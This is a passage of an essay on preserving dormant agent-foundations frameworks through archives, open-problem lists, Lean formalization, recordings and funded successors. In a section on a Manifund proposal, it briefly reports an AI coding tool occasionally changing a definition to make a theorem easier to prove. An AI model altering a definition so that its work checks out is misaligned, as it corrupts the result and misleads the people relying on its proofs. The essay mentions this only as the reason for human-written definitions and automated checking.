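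Citation studies reduce this bias by starting from all the papers in a database, including those that never attracted attention. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) summarizes an earlier study in which Anthony van Raan found that the longer a paper has gone with almost no citations, the less likely it is to awaken, or start being cited often, and that this chance falls rapidly. The length of the dormant period matters less for papers that still attract a few citations. Logical induction is still cited, so even if research on it has stopped, it is not in the almost uncited group. But van Raan measured attention, and a paper can be cited more often without anyone extending its results.

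Ke and colleagues analyzed 22.4 million papers that had all been cited at least once, so their study left out the most forgotten work. Citation databases also mostly don't cover forum posts, where much of the work on agent foundations appeared.

A better estimate would require records made before anyone knew the outcome, such as grant applications and the project lists of training programs. Demski published one such record, a 2024 call for collaborators on tiling agents, months before the group had results. With enough such records, one could count how many people set out to extend an old framework and how many of them had proved anything a few years later. No such count is known for alignment research.

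## What it takes to preserve a framework

When David Mumford revived invariant theory, he had Hilbert's proofs and his own reason for needing them. Anyone who returns to one of Garrabrant's frameworks in a few decades will also depend on what survives. In roughly increasing order of effort, people can preserve texts, explanations, lists of open problems with the reasons behind them, machine-checked statements and proofs, recorded discussions, and living researchers' ability to continue the work.

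### Texts and explanations

Texts cost almost nothing to keep. The 2016 logical induction paper by Garrabrant and colleagues is still free to download. The details and proofs of finite factored sets exist both as forum posts and as a paper, so they would survive the loss of either site. When it shut down, RAISE, which built online courses for people entering AI safety, posted the curriculum of a course on logic, set theory and computability in almost plain text so that people could easily find it.

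An archive can preserve only the parts of a framework that somebody wrote down. The LessWrong introduction to *Finite Factored Sets* promises future writing on embedded agency, but little of it has appeared.

Explanations take more work, requiring weeks or months from someone who understands the subject, but they preserve the background knowledge that a paper assumes. *Logical induction incomplete*, a guide on the Alignment Forum, aims to cover the entire 2016 logical induction paper and fill in the mathematics behind it. Judging by the title, its author never finished. Finite factored sets did better, with an illustrated guide whose author went on to do research on the framework, although the forum's index page for *Finite Factored Sets* is still marked as a stub.

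Explanations can also become outdated. The early guides to finite factored sets use Garrabrant's partitions, while the 2024 paper on factored space models uses functions. A newcomer who learns from the guides has to translate from partitions to functions before reading the latest results.

### Open problems and the reasons for them

A list of open problems preserves part of the agenda as well as the framework. It is most useful if it includes the reason each problem matters, because a newcomer can then tell whether a partial answer is worth having.

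*Open problems in AIXI agent foundations* does this for the theory of AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent. One group of problems concerns programs that may stop after printing a few symbols. If a program can print 00 and stop, the probability that its output begins with 00 is greater than the combined probability that it begins with 000 or 001. Ordinary probability theory requires the two to be equal, so its standard theorems don't directly apply, and a mathematician who has never heard of AIXI can see what is missing.

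*Abstract open problems*, a page on Critch's website, gives a similar reason for studying logical induction. Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating beliefs, often requires an integral that can be written down but is too hard to calculate. Logical induction describes how a computer can manage its uncertainty about the value of such an integral.

These lists probably take just days to write, but only the architect and a few colleagues can write them. Someone also has to judge the answers people propose. In a talk on open problems, Yudkowsky asked how an AI could replace itself with a better one that believes just as much mathematics, despite Löb's theorem. In *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, a reader tried a known trick on a simplified version and thought it had worked. Another reader helped find a problem with the proof, which would otherwise have left a wrong answer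 on the record, and the first reader posted a new attempt.

### What a computer can and can't check

Formalization is much more work. It means writing definitions and proofs in a language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. This records the steps that a written proof leaves out and can catch errors that reviewers miss, like the gap in Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem.

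Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give a good idea of the scale in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They extended their earlier work on programs that read each other's source code to about 159,000 lines of Lean, written in about two months, mostly by AI agents. About 96,000 of those lines establish a single assumption. Roughly, the assumption is that when a proof system can prove a statement, it can also prove that this proof exists, and the second proof isn't vastly longer than the first. Critch, Dennis and Russell had assumed in 2022 that the second proof's length grows only in proportion to the first's. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound and showed that it was enough.

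They also found an error in one of the 2022 paper's examples. A program called DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and his coauthors wrote that DIMCID would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but it defects against everyone once its search limit is large enough. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so a proof that DIMCID will defect also proves the statement it is looking for, and finding that proof makes it defect. Löb's theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists.

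The same paper settles an open problem about two other programs. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and turns every proof into another proof of the same length. If both programs cooperated with each other, this exchange would show that both defect, a contradiction. The same argument rules out both defecting. So exactly one cooperates, and it must be CupodBot, because DupocBot cooperates only when its opponent does.

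This argument depends on Duclaux and colleagues' definition of a proof's length as its number of symbols, with every symbol counting as one. If "cooperate" counted for more than "defect", swapping them could make a proof too long for the search to find. Lean can check that the result follows from this definition, but not whether the definition is the right way to measure a proof.

The problem is worse when a definition contains a mistake. For example, a finite factored set requires every factor to have at least two parts. If someone omits this condition when writing the definition in Lean, a partition with only one part also counts as a factor, even though it gives no information about the outcome. A set of seven outcomes would then have two factorizations instead of one, and Lean would accept a proof of the incorrect count.

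A mistake in formalizing logical induction could make its main theorem trivial. If the definition of "efficient trader" contained a condition that no program can meet, there would be no efficient traders to exploit a market, and every market would count as a logical inductor. Lean would then accept a very short proof that logical inductors exist.

One protection is to prove simple facts that should hold if the definitions are right. For finite factored sets, one could check that a set of seven outcomes has exactly one factorization. For logical induction, one could check that a market isn't a logical inductor if it always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. The faulty definitions would fail these tests, but passing them proves only that the definitions avoid those particular mistakes.

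A formal statement can be correct but hard to read. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) announced a Lean proof about debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. The statement gave both of its main properties the value 3/5. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, asked whether these were marks out of five. They were probabilities of success, which only needed to exceed one half. Irving called that version "pretty lazy" and said he should probably fix it.

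### Who writes the statements

Projects divide this work between people and AI in different ways. *CausalSmith* (2026) describes Causalean, a Lean library for causal inference. Its developers set the definitions themselves, AI agents draft the theorems and proofs, and a person checks that each formal statement matches the intended claim. Finite factored sets could fit well in Causalean, since it already covers the foundations of causal graphs.

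*EconCSLib* (2026), a library for research on economics and computation, also uses AI to check the statements. One model translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original paper, so the result can reveal a mistranslation. The developers warn that this model may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, so they built a dashboard where a person can compare the original statement, the Lean version and the back-translation.

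In a 2026 proposal on the funding site Manifund, *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a mathematician with some Lean experience plans to write the definitions, theorems and conjectures without AI assistance and mostly use AI for the proofs. One reason is that the mathematician had seen Claude Code, an AI programming tool, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove.

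For each piece of research, the applicant would produce:

- a short article in ordinary mathematical language, with definitions and statements but no proofs or intuitions,
- notes on any differences from the original,
- a Lean file with the same statements, simple tests of the definitions, and placeholders where most proofs should go,
- where possible, a second Lean file with the proofs.

A tool called Comparator would then check that the second Lean file proves exactly the statements in the first. Lean's public leaderboard for formalization problems uses it to verify submissions. Comparator would detect a definition that a model had changed, but not a mistake by the person who wrote the first file.

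| Project | Who fixes the definitions | Who writes the proofs | How people check the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duclaux and colleagues | People | Mostly AI | By reading ten basic definitions |
| Causalean | People | AI | By reviewing each statement |
| EconCSLib | AI translates them from papers | AI | By comparing translations on a dashboard |
| Manifund proposal | People | Mostly AI | By reading a short article, the Lean statements and simple tests |

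The proposal lists logical induction and work by John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy as possible material, but not Cartesian frames or finite factored sets. Once funded, the applicant would have asked people what they wanted. The budgets ranged from $7,000 for two months to $30,000 for six. In the smallest budget, $3,000 of the $3,500 a month would pay the applicant's salary and only $200 would pay for AI. The cost of such a project therefore depends mostly on how long a person needs to write the statements.

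Manifund showed no bids on the project in late July 2026, and nobody is known to have funded it since. Funding for formal mathematics is available elsewhere. The AI for Math Fund gave $18 million to 29 teams in its first round, according to Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant*, or about $620,000 per team. Two of the fund's grantees, David Roe and Andrew Sutherland, are taking a similar approach to number theory. MIT News' *AI for Math grants accelerate mathematical discovery* describes their plan to add statements from a large database to Lean's main library before anyone has formally proved them.

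Some formalization of agent foundations has gone ahead without that grant. Duclaux and colleagues cite A. M. Berns's Lean library, *Formalized Agent Foundations*, for its treatment of FairBot and related programs with unlimited proof searches. Ramana Kumar's work on Cartesian frames uses HOL, a proof assistant older than Lean. Other attempts remained unfinished. Gross's *lob*, which is online, contains two formalizations of Löb's theorem, one of them only "a start" that grew out of a MIRI workshop in June 2015.

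### Formal proofs need upkeep

Unlike a theorem, a formal proof is also software. Lean and its main library, Mathlib, change often. An old proof will still pass in the version of Lean it was written for, but anyone who wants to combine it with newer work has to update it.

*Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) measured how often proofs break in an archive of the same name, where AI agents collect completed formalizations and update them together. Upgrading from Lean 4.32 to a test version of 4.33 broke 100 of the archive's 143 projects. Five other upgrades broke between 2% and 75% of the projects then in the archive. AI agents did most of the repairs, although the move to the latest stable version needed more work after their first attempt.

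By September 2026, Lean Pool had 211 projects totaling more than three million lines of code. Adding a framework's proofs to such an archive would be cheaper than paying someone to maintain them separately. But the archive has its own bus factor, because somebody has to keep it running and pay for the agents.

Review also costs money. Lean Pool used AI to check whether projects proved what they claimed to prove. Of the 285 early reports with recorded cost estimates, half were estimated at 20 cents or less. Six reports from a redesigned service had a median price equivalent to $89, and Ilin later paused the service. He did not measure how accurate the reviews were.

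### Levine's repository and the Atlas

Lionel Levine's Math for AI Safety repository is the largest recent attempt to preserve open problems in the field. It grew out of roughly 200 pages of problems that Claude Fable wrote in July 2026. The problems that passed GPT-5.6 Sol's audit became the start of a master list, organized into eight research agendas. Readers can submit solutions, corrections, new problems and whole agendas.

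Levine also recommends the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which Mario Brčić maintains. It collects Lean proofs of results relevant to AI safety and includes verdicts on proposed solutions to problems from the repository. The two projects replace part of an architect's work by letting a newcomer find a precise problem and learn whether a solution is correct without knowing anyone in the field.

Garrabrant's frameworks are hardly present so far. Levine's survey explains logical induction as a way for a program to be partly confident about what an unfamiliar program will do before it has a proof. But none of its eight open problems concerns logical induction, Cartesian frames or finite factored sets, and Levine doesn't mention any result about them in the Atlas. The repository accepts submissions, so anyone could add Garrabrant's own lists of problems with little effort.

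Older lists of open problems have also favored active agendas, and a dormant framework has nobody to submit problems for it. In *contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar (2025) asked for problems to present at ODYSSEY, an alignment theory conference. His contributors already included people working on heuristic arguments and causal incentives, and he planned to include singular learning theory and several other subjects.

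### Recordings and people

Recordings are easy to make, but only if someone who knows the subject has time to talk. They capture the doubts, changes of mind and answers to questions that papers tend to leave out. Much of what is known about why Garrabrant left Cartesian frames comes from his interview on AXRP. But listeners can't ask a recording follow-up questions, and it is hard to search without a transcript. Someone also has to edit and publish it, and Demski's recordings of his meetings stalled at that stage.

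Funding a person who can carry on the work preserves the most of a framework, but it is also the most expensive option. The $144,000 Demski requested would pay for one researcher for a year, or almost five projects like the larger version of the Lean proposal. To raise the bus factor, that researcher also has to spend time with someone else who is learning to choose problems.

Several programs now train people in alignment theory, and Levine lists some of them for mathematicians. The Iliad Intensive is a month-long, full-time course in the theory for people with a background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Newcomers can do a first research project under a mentor through MATS or SPAR. In November 2025, the University of Sydney ran a seminar program, *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, for mathematicians who wanted to contribute but didn't know where to start. Its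 speakers included Cole Wyeth, who helped revive reflective oracles.

Conferences bring together people who already know the basics. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2025) invited applications for a five-day meeting at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from March 2 to 6, 2026. The planned attendance was about 35 people, a large part of a field with perhaps a few dozen researchers. Attending would take them a combined 175 days, or about eight months of work for one person, excluding travel.

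These programs preserve general skills better than they do any one framework. After a month of theory, a participant may be able to read the logical induction paper, but a month is too short to learn which of its open problems Garrabrant would have tried next and why. Participants are also free to pursue their own ideas, as Soares found that talented researchers usually do. Demski's group lasted longer than a course and concentrated on one agenda, and two of its members became his coauthors.

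### Can AI replace a missing successor?

AI models can now do much of the proving that a successor would have done. Ilin cites OpenAI's long AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, as an example of research that came with a Lean formalization. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had stood since 1946. Some of the remaining problems about finite factored sets look much easier than these, such as proving the missing direction of the fundamental theorem for infinitely many factors and finding a fast way to infer which variable comes first.

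*Formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp*, a Manifund proposal for a four-month trial of automated research into the inner workings of AI models, makes a case for using Lean in such work. Long AI-written arguments can look convincing and still contain small errors that human reviewers miss. Requiring every proof to pass Lean's kernel removes that risk for mathematical claims. This is a large advantage for a framework with no experts left, because nobody could check the proofs by hand.

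But the applicant who wanted to put alignment mathematics into Lean admitted that theoretical AI safety is "more bottlenecked by coming up with good definitions and conjectures" than by proofs. For example, researchers would like to prove that an AI system is safe, but they don't have a good mathematical definition of "safe". An AI model that can prove any precise statement doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to decide which statement to prove.

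In recent papers, people mostly make that decision. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text, wrote the Lean code and reviewed one another's work. The human author chose the questions, selected the results and checked the main definitions. Duclaux and colleagues also designed their own definitions and did not use AI to propose hypotheses or set the direction of the research.

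Levine's repository is an exception, since a model wrote the first version of its problems. This suggests that AI can do more of an architect's work than the usual division of labor implies. But Sol's audit did not test whether solving the problems would lead to further progress, and only later research can show that.

For now, AI raises the bus factor for some parts of an agenda more than for others. If Mayer stopped working on finite factored sets, a mathematician with a good AI model could probably continue work on the precisely stated problems. Garrabrant's definition of observation is harder, because a model could propose ten alternatives and prove theorems about each, but someone would have to judge which one describes what it means for an agent to observe something. No new theorem about any of the three frameworks is known to have come from an AI model, so AI's ability to continue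 even the precisely stated work is untested.

### The case against preserving everything

Preservation takes experts away from new research, and most dormant work never attracts attention again. Suppose formalizing a framework costs $30,000 and there is a one in 20 chance that anyone will ever use the result. The average cost per formalization that gets used is then $600,000, enough to pay for more than four years of Demski's research. Saving the original papers makes sense even if the chance of use is tiny, but formalizing all of them doesn't.

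Preservation can also give an outdated framework too much weight. Garrabrant dropped Cartesian frames as a theory of time because he thought factored sets were better. If the older framework had the best textbook and a complete Lean library, newcomers might start there for that reason alone. A warning at the top, with a list of the questions for which factored sets didn't replace Cartesian frames, would take much less work and help newcomers more.

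Definitions also change while a field is young. If someone had formalized finite factored sets in Lean in 2021, they would have used partitions, and much of their work would have been awkward to reuse after Mayer's reformulation two years later. One critic of a related plan to train people in Lean asked which mathematical questions an AI that produces formal proofs should tackle. Without a good answer, a formal library may preserve whatever was easiest to formalize.

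Another reason to wait on proofs is that AI models are getting better at writing Lean, so a proof that takes months today may take days in a few years. Anyone who needs the proof can produce it then, for the version of Lean in use at the time.

The same argument doesn't apply to definitions and reasons, which become harder to recover as people leave or forget. One official aim of Google DeepMind's collection of unsolved problems in Lean, described in *Scaling the mathematics open problem benchmark*, is to clarify what conjectures mean. For logical induction, that would mean writing the statements now, with simple tests, and asking at least one of the five people who wrote the 2016 paper whether the statements match what the group intended.
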